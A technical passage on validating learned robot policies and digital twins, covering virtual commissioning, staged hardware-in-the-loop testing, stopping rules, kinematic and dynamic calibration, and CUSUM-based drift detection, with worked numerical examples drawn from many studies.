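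The cost of building a model may be one reason that many companies commission cells without a digital twin. Schamp and colleagues write that Flemish automation companies did most commissioning on the real hardware, and Silicon Saxony reports a similar finding from the Fraunhofer IWU research institute about machine makers in Saxony. *RobotGraffiti* (2024) describes an augmented-reality tool that partly automates the modeling. It also notes that companies often spread the cost by continuing to use the model after the cell starts operating.

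Evidence about faults is thinner than evidence about time. In Automation World's *Virtual Commissioning of a Robotic Cell*, the developers of a parcel-sorting robot said the virtual stage revealed mechanical interference and programming errors that they would otherwise have missed until the system was built. To judge the method, one would also want to know how many faults turned up afterward. A factory could find out without a comparison group by logging every fault found on site and checking whether the model could have shown it.

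### Claims of 99% accuracy

In March 2026, ABB announced RobotStudio HyperReality, which combines its simulation software with NVIDIA's Omniverse graphics and simulation tools, and planned to release it in the second half of the year. ABB claimed in the announcement that robots can bridge the sim-to-real gap "with up to 99 percent accuracy". Its president said that what robots learn in simulation "translates perfectly into the real world", Manufacturing Dive reported.

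ABB uses the 99% figure in at least three ways. It is the accuracy with which robots cross the gap, the correlation between simulated and real robot behavior, and the accuracy with which the electronics manufacturer Foxconn will move trained robots to its production line. ABB doesn't explain how it measured any of them, and they would mean very different things. Suppose the figure is a correlation between simulated and real gripper positions, and those positions have a standard deviation of 300 mm along the path. A correlation of 0.99 would then leave a typical error of

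300 × √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 42 mm

even after correcting any constant offset. An error of 4 cm would ruin almost any assembly task. If 99% is instead the share of assemblies that succeed, one in every hundred fails.

Part of the claim is well founded. ABB's emulated controller runs the same firmware as the physical one, so the simulated paths and timing should match the commanded motion closely. ABB also measures each robot's geometry and corrects for it, which it says reduces positioning errors from 8–15 mm to about 0.5 mm. This accuracy matters for offline programming because the target positions come from a model. But neither the firmware nor the calibration determines whether a part slips in the gripper or a reflection interferes with the camera.

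Rockwell Automation is also adding NVIDIA's tools to its simulation platform, according to Automation World's *Rockwell Automation Integrates NVIDIA Omniverse Into Emulate3D* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says Four Robot Makers Are Adopting Its Simulation Tools* (2026) lists the four as ABB, FANUC, KUKA and Yaskawa. It also reports that NVIDIA's September 2026 guidance calls for checks of a robot's hardware, software, AI behavior and operating conditions during deployment.

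### When a learned policy replaces the fixed program

*Online Simulation at Machine Level* (2024), a review, notes that programmers traditionally hardcode a robot's movements and that such robots typically have no sensors to detect workpieces or obstacles. This makes them easy to test, because if the arm in the gear cell clears the door frame by 5 cm in one cycle, it will do so in the next unless something in the cell has moved.

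A learned policy can take a different path when a blank lies at a different angle, so one successful cycle is very little evidence that the policy is reliable. At 95% confidence, it rules out only failure rates above 95%. By the 3/n rule, showing that a policy fails less than once in 200 cycles takes about 600 cycles without a failure.

Engineers can keep some of the old certainty by leaving the safety logic in fixed programs. If the PLC blocks the arm from entering the machine until the door is open, the interlock doesn't depend on the policy. They can test it by replacing the policy with a simple program that commands the arm to enter at the worst moments. If the robot controller enforces a boundary around the arm's workspace, they can check the boundary for collisions instead of checking every possible path. The PLC also needs a time limit, in case the policy never finishes, and a separate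 sensor to confirm that the blank is seated. A policy may leave a part halfway in, and control programs often fail to handle such undefined states.

The tests also need to cover how the scene changes as the robot works. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes robots that insert and solder cables in a working factory. An early version of the insertion policy had a low success rate and was sensitive to previously soldered cables in the camera's view. A test that always started with an empty board would have missed that sensitivity. Cropping the images and giving the policy the coordinates of the hole made it more robust. Both soldered joints that failed in the factory involved black cable. Two failures don't establish a cause, but they are a reason to vary cable color in a test.

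A better use of the simulated cell is to map the conditions under which a policy works. *Simulation-based Learning of Electrical Cabinet Assembly Using Robot Skills* (2026) trained policies in simulation to mount electrical terminals on a rail, then tested them in 1,034 real assemblies with the rail shifted by up to 5 mm and rotated by up to 8°. With one type of terminal, success rates reached 100% over most of the range and fell only at the full 8°. An engineer can turn this result into a requirement for the cell, such as a fixture that holds the rail within 6°, and then check the fixture.

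Success rates from simulation still need correcting. In *Visual Sim-to-Real Learning for Robotic Insertion under Geometric Variations* (2026), a policy that inserts steel reinforcing bars into a rack succeeded in about 96% of simulated trials and 137 of 150 real ones (91.3%). The real robot failed about twice as often, so a factory that planned its repair work from the simulation would assign too few people to it. In front of the two most distracting backgrounds, a marble pattern and a pile of clutter, the robot succeeded in four of six trials.

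### Learned robots in factories

Many of the announcements about training robots in virtual factories involve Foxconn, and most of them describe plans. NVIDIA wrote that robot arms in Foxconn's virtual factory "may learn" to pick up a server and place it on a mobile robot. Wen-Yee Lee of Reuters reported that Foxconn would deploy humanoids at its server plant in Houston; the target in earlier talks was the first quarter of 2026. ABB describes its project with Foxconn, the assembly of a tiny metal part for consumer electronics, as a pilot. At the November 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, NVIDIA presented simulation as a way to teach robots to align gears and connect cables, but *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes this as help for researchers, not as factory results.

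NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics trained Digit with NVIDIA's simulators and deployed it at the logistics company GXO and the parts manufacturer Schaeffler. The Digit that Dao and Fern used fell whenever they commanded it to walk backward. The deployments show that customers found some use for the robot, but not how well the simulation had predicted its failures.

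The most detailed recent figures come from NVIDIA and Foxconn's work on test trays for GB300 servers, which ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* (2026) summarizes (the title means "the machines that make the machines"). The robots have to fit a busbar, a metal strip that carries power, and plug in four cables:

| Task | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the busbar | Over 95% success, 160 seconds | 99.5% success, 124 seconds |
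| Plug in the cables | 90–95% success, 40 seconds per cable | 72 seconds for all four |

The busbar target allows one failure in 200, while a 95% success rate means one in 20. If the cable figure applies to each cable separately and failures are independent, all four cables would go in on only 66 to 81% of trays. The companies don't consider the technology ready for mass use yet, partly because the two arms are hard to coordinate. ServerNews doesn't connect the results to a digital twin, so we can't tell from them whether a twin would have predicted these success rates.

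At the target speed, 600 busbar cycles would take about 21 hours, so a factory could check the success rate of a task this short on the real robot in about a day. It could then use simulation mainly for dangerous faults and for work done before the robot arrives. Low production volumes make checking on the real robot harder. NVIDIA chose adaptable robots for these trays because designs change quickly and production volumes are fairly small, so each new design provides fewer real cycles to learn from.

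Outsiders may have trouble checking such results. *PAKT* (2026) tests a learning method on two tasks from an electronics production line, one of which is also inserting a busbar, but for confidentiality reasons it doesn't include the full geometry. Another laboratory can't rebuild the cell in its own simulator without the full geometry.

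## Hardware-in-the-loop and staged physical tests

Emulated controllers let engineers test a factory cell's programs before the cell exists. Teams testing a learned policy can go further and replace the simulation piece by piece. When the robot misbehaves, few things will then have changed since the last successful test. A *hardware-in-the-loop test* runs real controllers or components against a simulated remainder of the system. A cautious team might go through these stages, though few projects use all of them:

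| Stage | What becomes physical | What remains simulated or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Second simulator | Nothing, but the policy meets physics it was not trained on | Everything |
| Real control computer | Computing time and the handling of messages | Motors, sensors, body and surroundings |
| Real motors or sensors on a bench | The friction, limits and noise of those parts | The rest of the robot and its load |
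| Suspended or tethered robot | The whole body, with all joints moving together | Carrying its full weight and moving freely |
| Padded objects and dummies | Contact with something outside the robot | The hardness and weight of real objects, and people's reactions |
| Restricted speed | The real task with real objects | Momentum and timing at working speed |
| Supervised site trial | The site's light, floors, network and people | Months of work without a supervisor |

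### Checks in a second simulator

A second simulator takes few resources to run and can reveal that a policy depends on peculiarities of the first. In *SimEX* (2026), a coding agent developed tools for a barcode-scanning task in MuJoCo. Methods that used those tools started with a success rate near zero in another simulator, Isaac Sim, then improved sharply after one trial and one repair there. The effect of switching simulators also depends on the motion. In *UniLab* (2026), moving motion-imitation policies between two simulators changed the average error in joint position by at most 3 mm for a dance but by up to 19 mm for a flip off a wall.

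The humanoid workflow in *AGILE* trains policies in Isaac Lab and exports each one with a file that lists the joint order, the sensor readings the policy expects and the scaling of its commands. The same file configures the policy in MuJoCo and on the robot. Without it, somebody has to re-create these details by hand, and swapping two joints can cause an error that nobody notices. The researchers then run scripted and random commands in both simulators and measure how well the robot follows them, how jerkily it moves and whether its joints exceed their limits.

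These checks stopped some policies before they reached a robot. Policies that consistently violated joint limits in Isaac Lab reliably failed to transfer to MuJoCo, so the researchers trained them further. A standard recipe for imitating a dance also failed in MuJoCo and needed more randomization and smoother commands.

The policies that passed ran on two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. The researchers had no motion-capture system, so they assessed the hardware transfer only qualitatively. A trial counted as a success if the robot stayed stable and completed its task, so a robot could walk noticeably slower than commanded and still pass. A version of the dance policy trained without one smoothing method passed, although its motors made an audible high-frequency noise. The hardware pictures show walking, standing up and dancing, but the reported 90% success rate for picking up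 an object and putting it down comes from simulation.

A second simulator can also test the software that connects the policy to the robot. For walking robots, *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) describes using the same sensor and motor interfaces in the Gazebo simulator and on the hardware. In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) run each policy in MuJoCo to try different physics, then in Webots with the robot's deployment interface to test the connecting software. Neither check reveals an error that all the simulators share, which is a reason to compare the second simulator with hardware, as Morgenstein and colleagues did for the Apollo humanoid.

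### A docking test with a 16-millisecond delay

Zebenay, Boge and colleagues (2013), in *Analytical and experimental stability investigation of a hardware-in-the-loop satellite docking simulator*, describe a test rig at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. An industrial robot pushes a spring-mounted probe against a metal sheet to reproduce two satellites touching. The contact is real, but the satellites exist only in software. The test runs in a loop:

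1. A sensor measures the contact force 1,000 times a second.
2. A program calculates how two free-floating satellites would move under that force.
3. Every 4 milliseconds, the program sends the robot a new position for the probe.
4. The robot reaches that position 16 milliseconds later, which changes the compression of the spring and therefore the force.

Because of the delay, the measured force corresponds to a slightly earlier position. The real spring is therefore compressed too little and pushes back too weakly while the simulated satellites approach, then is compressed too much and pushes too hard while they separate. In the first tests, the probe arrived at 21 mm/s and left at up to 26.5 mm/s, a gain of up to 59% in kinetic energy. A passive spring cannot add energy, so the extra energy came from the rig.

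The researchers model the loop as

m·a(t) = −k·x(t − h) − b·v(t − h)

Here m is the reduced mass of the two satellites, x is the compression of the spring, v and a are the corresponding velocity and acceleration, k is the stiffness, b is the damping and h is the delay. For short delays, the loop is stable only if b is greater than about k·h. The program can add the missing damping as a calculated force that opposes the motion.

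With a stiffness of 1,066 N/m and a delay of 16 milliseconds, k·h, the damping predicted by Zebenay and colleagues' formula, is 17 N·s/m. In the tests, it took about 30 N·s/m, nearly twice as much, to keep the probe from leaving faster than it arrived, though they call the agreement very good. One possible reason for the difference is that the robot stalled for about 100 milliseconds while reversing direction, which a constant delay does not represent.

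They also used the rig to reproduce a collision measured at Tohoku University, where a body floated on a cushion of air. They set the damping to 90 N·s/m to reproduce the rebound speed, which the rig then matched exactly. The peak force was 4.6 N on the rig and 5.0 N in the Tohoku experiment. The force is the better evidence that the rig is realistic, because the damping wasn't chosen to match it.

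The soft spring made this test much easier by prolonging contact, which lasts about π√(m/k), or roughly three-quarters of a second here. With a stiffness of a million newtons per meter, contact would last 25 milliseconds, hardly longer than the delay. *Modeling, Stability Analysis, and Testing of a Hybrid Docking Simulator* (2014), about the same facility, warns that a contact shorter than the delay can make the results inconsistent and the loop unstable, and can eventually damage the rig.

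### Delays on the robot

A delay missing from the simulator affects an ordinary robot more directly. At 1 m/s, a 50-millisecond delay adds 5 cm of travel before the robot responds. Lee notes that a filter used to smooth noisy sensor readings or sudden commands also delays them, and recommends putting an equivalent filter in the simulator. A simple filter with a 5 Hz cutoff delays slow signals by about 32 milliseconds.

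Hardware-in-the-loop tests need to measure the longest delays as well as the average, because one late command can cause a collision. *SimPRIVE* (2025) describes a physical rover that drives while its software receives sensor readings from a virtual world, so it can hit virtual obstacles without damage. The round trip between rover and simulator took over 200 milliseconds in 15 of 10,000 cycles. At ten cycles a second, that is about one long delay a minute. A rover moving at 1 m/s would travel at least 20 cm during each one. Because these delays came from the messages between the rover and the simulator, the test setup itself could cause a virtual collision.

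Engineers can also introduce delays on purpose. *Beyond the Control Equations* (2026), a study of robot control software, recommends stating a controller's timing assumptions, testing the controller when that timing is disturbed, and checking that it responds safely to missing or invalid signals. A good first setup connects the real control computer to a simulated arm, so that a late command cannot move a physical one.

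### One arm policy at four stages

*Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deniz, Parsons and Auat Cheein, 2026) reports results at each stage of testing for a policy that moves a Unitree G1's arm toward a target, as a step toward picking apples. An attempt succeeds if the hand gets within 4 cm and 8.6° of the target pose.

| Stage | Attempts | Success |
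|---|---|---|
| Training simulator, where joints move exactly as commanded | 1,000 | 69.9% |
| MuJoCo, with motor limits and imperfect tracking | 200 | 46% |
| MuJoCo, restricted targets | 20 | 95% |
| Physical robot, restricted targets | 30 | 100% |

The success rate in the training simulator was 71% on the 200 targets used in MuJoCo. The added physics therefore lowered the success rate by about 25 percentage points, and the researchers learned this without risking the robot.

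The rise to 95% and 100% came from leaving out some targets in the last two stages. These were targets the arm couldn't reach and those within 10 cm of the robot's torso, where the arm could get stuck. The arm could get within 2 cm of only 30% of the points sampled from the intended apple-picking area. The hardware result is therefore good evidence that the policy works on the remaining targets, but not that the robot would reach most apples in a tree. Even on the remaining targets, 30 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

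The hardware logs also recorded joint speeds of up to 8.8 radians per second, although the training simulator limited every joint to 2.5. The cause could be sensor noise or the way the real controller pulls the arm toward its target. Every trial met the accuracy requirement, so a team that checked only accuracy would have missed the discrepancy.

### Deciding when to start, stop and move on

A team must meet an *entry criterion* before starting a stage and an *exit criterion* before moving on to the next. A *stopping rule* is a condition for ending a trial already under way. It is best to write all of these down beforehand, because people can easily find excuses for a bad run once they have seen it.

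*DexDICE* (2026) tested each method for a wheeled robot 250 times in a simulator calibrated to that robot, then ten times on the robot itself. It checked each policy for safe and sensible behavior in simulation before running it on the robot. Such a check is more useful with a numerical limit, and the limit has to address the specific danger. Suppose a control computer passes its test if 99.9% of commands arrive on time. At 50 commands a second, 180 could still be late every hour, so the test should also limit the longest delay.

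The criterion should also specify the test conditions. In *AGILE*, one policy's average error in forward speed was 0.070 m/s on a scripted test and 0.142 m/s under random commands, so with a limit of 0.1 m/s it would pass the first test and fail the second. The scripted test is better for spotting small changes between versions, because 50-second random tests varied by about 0.02 m/s from run to run.

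A stopping rule worked as intended aboard the International Space Station in May 2025. Researchers from the US Naval Research Laboratory had trained a policy to fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped NASA robot 30 cm wide that moves with fans. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin et al., 2025) reports that the policy reached about 92% of its targets in the training simulator. The researchers then tested it in a second simulator that runs the robot's own control code, and on a granite table where an identical robot floats on air. The table test used real fans and a real onboard computer, but the robot could only slide and turn in one plane.

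Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* that the policy completed several maneuvers on the station and then failed its first docking attempt. When the position error passed a preset threshold, the software automatically switched to NASA's standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator started a second attempt, which succeeded. The researchers suspect that the robot's position estimate was wrong, but could not establish the cause.

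This rule worked because Astrobee had a safe state to switch to. A walking humanoid often doesn't have one, so its team may need a safety rope as well as a stopping threshold. Stopped trials should also appear in the results, because otherwise a cautious stopping rule would make a policy look better than it is. ANYbotics counted safety stops as failed missions.

### Returning to an earlier stage

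Any change to the robot can invalidate earlier results. *Real-time Testing of Satellite Attitude Control With a Reaction Wheel Hardware-In-the-Loop Platform* (2025) describes moving a satellite's controller from a simulator to a small embedded computer, then connecting real reaction wheels, which turn a satellite by changing their spin. The wheels could not always produce torques that were feasible in simulation, so the researchers adjusted the controller's settings. After such an adjustment, engineers need to repeat the earlier simulations because they used the old settings.

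A new policy can behave very differently even if it does the same job. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) compares two policies on a stair-climbing robot, with 50 trials up and down stairs for each. The first policy completed 49 trials and the second completed all 50, but the first hit the stairs with the robot's lower legs in 33 trials, while the second never did. A team that switched from the second policy to the first without repeating the hardware test could damage the robot's legs and see little change in the completion rate.

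The stage at which retesting starts depends on what changed. A larger neural network may take longer to run, so the team has to test it again on the control computer. A new motor needs a bench test, and a new gripper pad mainly needs new contact tests. Retraining can change any behavior, which is a reason to start again from the simulators. The simulator tests can run automatically overnight, and the team can then repeat a smaller set of physical trials that includes earlier failures.

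### How precautions change the behavior

A rope that protects a robot can also help it walk. For *A Letter on Progress Made on Husky Carbon* (2022), researchers hung a legged robot from a pulley that set how much weight its legs carried. *Towards dynamic Narrow path walking on NU's Husky* (2023) reports that in later tests of the same robot, the ropes also restricted how it pitched and turned. If a rope carries 30% of a robot's weight, the motors work less hard, but the feet also lose 30% of their maximum friction. The test can therefore hide an overloaded knee and cause a slip that would not happen without the rope.

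Rigid supports prevent a robot from moving in some directions. The gantry in *Analysis of Harpy's Constrained Trotting and Jumping Maneuver* (2025) weighs only about 300 g, but it stops a two-legged robot from moving sideways, rolling or turning. Tests with it are useful for studying forward motion, but they don't show whether the robot can avoid falling sideways. A slack rope interferes less, and a force sensor in the rope would show when it went tight. Engineers could count each time this happened as a possible fall.

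The support can also be active. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot arm protects a small humanoid while it learns, pushes it to test its balance and sets it upright after failures. The arm cannot carry full-sized humanoids, which need this protection most.

Low speed hides errors in timing and friction. The 50-millisecond delay adds 5 cm of travel at 1 m/s but only 5 mm at 0.1 m/s. In the sliding-box example, the wrong friction coefficient causes an error of 7 cm for a release at 1 m/s but less than 2 cm at 0.5 m/s. It is therefore safer to raise the speed in steps, comparing the errors at each step with the simulator's predictions, than to go straight from a successful slow test to full speed.

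Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*, first tested a racing drone's policy with real flight dynamics and simulated depth images, so a missed obstacle could not break anything. They then flew the drone around real obstacles with a real depth camera. It completed every lap in both tests, but its lap time on the S-shaped course rose from 3.5 to 4.3 seconds. They had lowered the target speed from over 10 m/s to 8 m/s for the real flights, which explains at least part of the slowdown and could explain all of it, so the lap times don't show whether the real camera made the task harder. The nine real flights also used a motion-capture system to locate the drone, which a drone outdoors would not have.

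Some behaviors cannot be tested slowly, such as a humanoid swinging from bar to bar, which needs momentum to reach the next one. In the *SwingBot* (2026) trials, an operator triggered each change of command by remote control, and a trial ended at the first failed swing. Both precautions protected the robot, but they meant the trials did not test whether it could time the changes itself or what it would do after missing a bar.

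Padding can make a task easier or harder. A foam copy of an object is more forgiving when the gripper closes too hard, but it is lighter and easier to knock away, like the plastic bin in the SO-101 trials. A soft floor reduces damage from falls but may help cause them, as TOCABI's falls on the gym mat suggest.

People also change the test. *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (2023) notes that an operator often has to help a legged robot into its starting state before a push. In a site trial, a supervisor may move a chair out of the way or press the stop button just before a collision. Each intervention needs a record of what the person saw and did, because otherwise the shift will look uneventful in the log.

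## Calibrating a digital twin and detecting drift

A robot and its surroundings keep changing after the site trial. Gears wear, somebody knocks a camera out of alignment, or a supplier switches to slipperier packaging. Engineers can detect such changes by comparing the robot's behavior with its digital twin's predictions, but only if the twin matched that particular robot to begin with.

### Fitting the geometry and the cameras

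Kinematic calibration corrects the lengths and angles that the twin uses to calculate the gripper's position. *Transmission Error Compensation for Industrial Robots Using Fourier Series* (2026) cites average position errors of 0.97 mm for an ABB arm with a 1.45 m reach and 4.26 mm for a KUKA arm with a 2.7 m reach, and notes that digital twins usually leave such errors out.

Tobuschat, Duenser and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics*, used a laser tracker to measure the tool position of a KUKA KR30 in 4,571 poses. They then adjusted a model of the robot to fit the measurements. Correcting the model's geometry reduced the average error from about 7.6 mm to 0.10 mm, and adding bending under load, thermal expansion and gear errors reduced it to 0.027 mm. These errors are for poses measured at different times from those used for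 fitting. But the robot had warmed up, stood still for each measurement and always approached from the same direction, so the error could well be larger in ordinary work.

Engineers calibrate a camera in a similar way, by photographing a board with a known pattern from several angles. A program then adjusts the focal length, lens distortion and camera position until the predicted corners of the pattern match those in the photographs. For a wrist camera, the program also uses the arm's joint angles to find the camera's position and orientation on the arm, so it is best to calibrate the arm first. A camera that turns by only half a degree misplaces an object 1 m away by about 9 mm.

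### Fitting friction, mass and delay

To fit the parameters that govern motion, engineers record the robot's commands and movements, then search for the values with which the simulator reproduces them best:

minimize over θ: Σ ‖f(s_t, a_t; θ) − s_{t+1}‖²

Here s_t is the recorded state at step t, a_t is the command, and f is the simulator's prediction of the next state. The parameters θ can include masses, friction coefficients and delays. Roboticists call fitting θ to recorded data *system identification*.

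Teams differ in how many parameters they fit. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) adjusts only the gains of the joint controllers, while *REALM* (2025) fits 14 friction and rotor-inertia values. *SimVLA* (2026) describes running 4,096 simulations at once, which cut the parameter search from hours to minutes.

### Why a good fit can have the wrong parameters

A digital twin can match the recording used to calibrate it and still have the wrong parameters. Suppose a motor pushes a sled along a rail with force F = m·a + c·v, where m is the mass, c the damping, a the acceleration and v the speed. In the recording, the sled only speeds up, and its acceleration in m/s² always equals its speed in m/s. A mass of 2 kg with a damping of 1 N·s/m then fits exactly as well as a mass of 1 kg with a damping of 2 N·s/m, because both give a force of 3 N at 1 m/s. But if the power fails at that speed, the sled coasts m·v/c,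 which is 2 m with the first pair and 0.5 m with the second, so a twin with the wrong pair would get the stopping distance wrong by a factor of four.

Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a similar two-parameter system in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*. Two recordings gave almost equally good fits, but only the fit from the recording that separated the parameters found the right values and predicted new motion well. They conclude that a close match to the recorded motion is not enough to show that the calibration is correct.

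Their remedy is to choose test motions in which each parameter has an effect that the others can't reproduce. For the sled, that means pushing it hard from a standstill, when damping barely matters, and then driving it at a constant speed, when mass doesn't matter. They tested this on a simulated Unitree Go2 with 50 unknown parameters. Policies retrained in the resulting simulator fell 0.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% after calibration on ordinary walking and 22% without calibration.

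The benefit on hardware was much smaller. On a Booster K1 humanoid, the designed motions reduced the prediction error score by 14.4%, compared with 11.9% for ordinary motions. Control of the robot improved little, and most of the mismatch remained after fitting 60 parameters.

Some parameters can't be separated with a given kind of measurement. Tobuschat and colleagues point out that doubling both the weight of a robot's links and the stiffness of its joints doesn't change how much it sags. They fixed one mass to get a single answer, and two of the other fitted masses came out negative because the model assumed the wrong centers of mass. The twin still predicts positions very accurately, but those masses are unsuitable for calculating the force of a collision.

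It helps to fit a digital twin's parameters in stages. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) describes a model with 98 unknowns per arm, which a single fit generally cannot determine uniquely. The researchers first moved each joint at constant speeds to find its friction, then swung it at five frequencies to find its rotor inertia. They also limited each link's estimated mass to between 50% and 150% of its design value.

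Another check is to repeat the fit from different starting values. In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026), 25 repetitions gave nearly identical values for three motor parameters. This shows the data favor one answer, but it can still be wrong if the model leaves out an important effect.

### Ordinary motion and motion near failure

Engineers usually calibrate with gentle motions to protect the robot. *Tune to Learn* (2026) swung every joint by 0.1 radians, about 6°, for four seconds. If a motion never reaches the motor's torque limit, any limit above the torque used fits the recording equally well. The twin may then predict that the robot can recover from a stumble when the real motor is too weak. Falls are also hard to calibrate from, as the failed attempt to correct Digit's simulator showed.

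*Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm* (Oaki, Yamane and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a fitted model can be trusted beyond the data used to fit it. The team checked whether each model was physically possible, meaning that every motion has positive kinetic energy. A model that fails this check can accelerate a joint the wrong way. Of 160 initial fits, 69 passed in the postures the arm had visited during recording, but only 30 passed across its whole range. The failures were concentrated in postures with the shoulder raised and the elbow folded, which people routinely move this arm through.

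How densely the check samples postures also matters. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers accepted a model after checking about 7,000 postures. When they checked 221,875, the same model failed in roughly 250 to 280 of them.

### Replaying recorded commands

*Offline replay error* measures how closely the twin follows the robot. Engineers start the simulator in the robot's recorded state, feed it the recorded commands and compare the two motions. Aljalbout and colleagues define it as

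E = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim,t − s_real,t‖

where T is the number of time steps. The simulator receives the same commands whatever happens, so no policy corrects the growing difference. Longer recordings therefore tend to give larger errors, especially for legged robots. Restarting the simulation from the recorded state every half second or so avoids this, but it also hides errors that build up slowly.

An average can hide a brief, serious error. If the simulated gripper is 5 cm off for 0.2 seconds of a 10-second recording and perfect otherwise, the average error is only 1 mm. *SimVLA* accepts a set of parameters only if the errors in gripper position, gripper rotation and joint angles all stay below their limits at every time step.

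A high replay error is strong evidence of a bad twin, but a low one is weaker evidence of a good twin. Different parameter values may fit the recording equally well, as in the sled example. Replaying commands also doesn't test the camera images or how the policy reacts to them.

### Detecting a small, lasting change

Operators can monitor drift by having the robot repeat one fixed test motion, such as an unloaded swing of the arm, at regular intervals. Replay errors from ordinary work are harder to compare, because faster work can raise the error even if no part has worn.

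A *cumulative-sum test* adds up small deviations that would look harmless one at a time. Let y be the latest replay error minus its usual value, divided by its usual standard deviation. After each test, the program updates two sums:

C⁺ = max(0, previous C⁺ + y − 0.5)

C⁻ = max(0, previous C⁻ − y − 0.5)

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when either of its two running sums exceeds 5. The 0.5 subtracted from each reading in the upper sum, C⁺, is an allowance that cancels ordinary noise. For example, readings of 1.2, 0.3 and 1.9 take C⁺ from 0 to 0.7, then 0.5, then 1.9. If the error rises permanently by one standard deviation, C⁺ grows by about 0.5 per test and reaches 5 after about ten tests.

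*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online statistics text, gives the average number of tests before an alarm and compares it with a simpler rule that reacts to any single reading more than three standard deviations from normal:

| Lasting change in the error | Cumulative sum | Three-standard-deviation rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 38 | 155 |
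| 1 standard deviation | 10.4 | 44 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The simpler rule is slightly faster for large changes, such as damage from a collision, so it makes sense to run both. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best allowance is half the change the team wants to detect.

With one test an hour, the cumulative sum detects a one-standard-deviation change in about ten hours and raises a false alarm about every 19 days. A team that monitors seven joints separately gets a false alarm about every 66 hours if the joints' errors are independent.

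These figures assume that the usual error and its spread are known exactly, and that readings are independent and normally distributed. If a team estimates the usual error from only four tests, the estimate will typically be off by about half a standard deviation. In the test, that mistake looks the same as a real change and triggers a false alarm after about 38 readings. Readings taken milliseconds apart are also far from independent. iTeh's *Control charts*, which outlines the ISO standard on these tests, lists such dependence as a special case.

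### Robots measured over hours and weeks

Temperature is a common reason for readings to drift together. In *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots*, Bauer, Neher and colleagues (2026) cite a 40 to 60% change in friction parameters for a 50 °C temperature difference. Standard industrial robots have no sensor for gearbox lubricant temperature, so the researchers estimated it from the motor's motion and a sensor on the housing.

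| Study | What the researchers measured | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobuschat and colleagues | Tool position of a KUKA arm, with a laser tracker | About 14 hours | Position drifted slowly with room temperature |
| Bauer and colleagues | Temperatures of one large robot joint on a bench | Runs of about 4 hours and a 12-hour cooldown | Estimated lubricant temperature was off by 1.3 °C on average |
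| Oaki and colleagues | Joint angles and motor commands of a low-cost arm | Repeats 19 minutes to 26 days apart | Refitting changed the prediction error by 0.45 to 3.55% |

These studies show that a monitor for wear has to account for temperature and normal variation between runs. A monitor that doesn't account for temperature could raise an alarm every Monday morning, when the gearboxes are cold. On the low-cost arm, a 2% change in prediction error would be within the normal variation. None of the studies tested an alarm, so they don't show how reliably a monitor would detect wear on a working robot.

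*Digital Twin Degradation* (2026) applies a sequential test to three industrial control datasets and treats a lasting mismatch between the system and its twin as a possible cyberattack. On a robot, the same mismatch could come from wear, a faulty sensor or lost messages, so engineers would still have to find the cause after an alarm.

### Finding what changed

Different checks can separate changes in the robot, the objects, the site and the policy:

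| Change | How to detect it | Simulated tests to review |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, such as a worn gear | Replay error rises on the unloaded test motion | Any that depend on that joint |
| Objects, such as heavier parts | The unloaded test is normal, but motor torque changes when the gripper holds a part | Those that include the object |
| Site, such as a moved camera or worn table | A fixed marker shifts in the image, or a test push slides farther | Those that depend on that view or surface |
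| Policy, such as a retrained network | The software version changes | All tests of the policy's behavior |

*Scalable Real2Sim* (2025) describes a method that fits the arm's parameters before estimating those of an object in its gripper. Repeating the arm's calibration first keeps joint wear from inflating the estimate of the object's mass. In work on additive manufacturing, *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) proposes tracking which model parameters new data would change most. This could speed up diagnosis on a robot, but it may point to the wrong cause if two parameters have similar effects.

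A new policy may move the robot faster or into postures that the twin's calibration never covered. This doesn't make the calibration wrong, but engineers should replay the new policy's motions as well.

### When earlier simulated tests no longer count

A confirmed change invalidates a simulated test if it could alter the result. *BALLAST* (2026), a study of a simulated industrial plant, puts the retraining threshold for its twin at about 15% drift, but no single percentage would suit every robot test. In the sliding-box example, a box pushed at 1 m/s has to stop within 15 cm. If μ falls by 20%, from 0.5 to 0.4, the box stops at 12.7 cm and the push still succeeds. A drop of only 6%, from 0.35 to 0.33, increases the stopping distance from 14.6 to 15.4 cm, so the push fails.

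A robot can fail at the new value even if it was tested over a range that includes it. The same push succeeded in 87% of simulations with μ between 0.3 and 0.6, but it fails every time on a table where wear has changed μ to 0.32. Engineers need to look up the results near the new value, and rerun the tests if there are too few of them. They also need to recalculate any overall success rate, because the conditions it averaged over have changed.

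A correction based on paired trials, such as SureSim's, no longer applies once the twin is updated, because those trials measured the old twin's errors. The real outcomes remain valid if the robot, the task and the policy are unchanged, and engineers can rerun the simulated half of each pair. If the robot has changed, they need new real trials.

### How automatic updates can hide a fault

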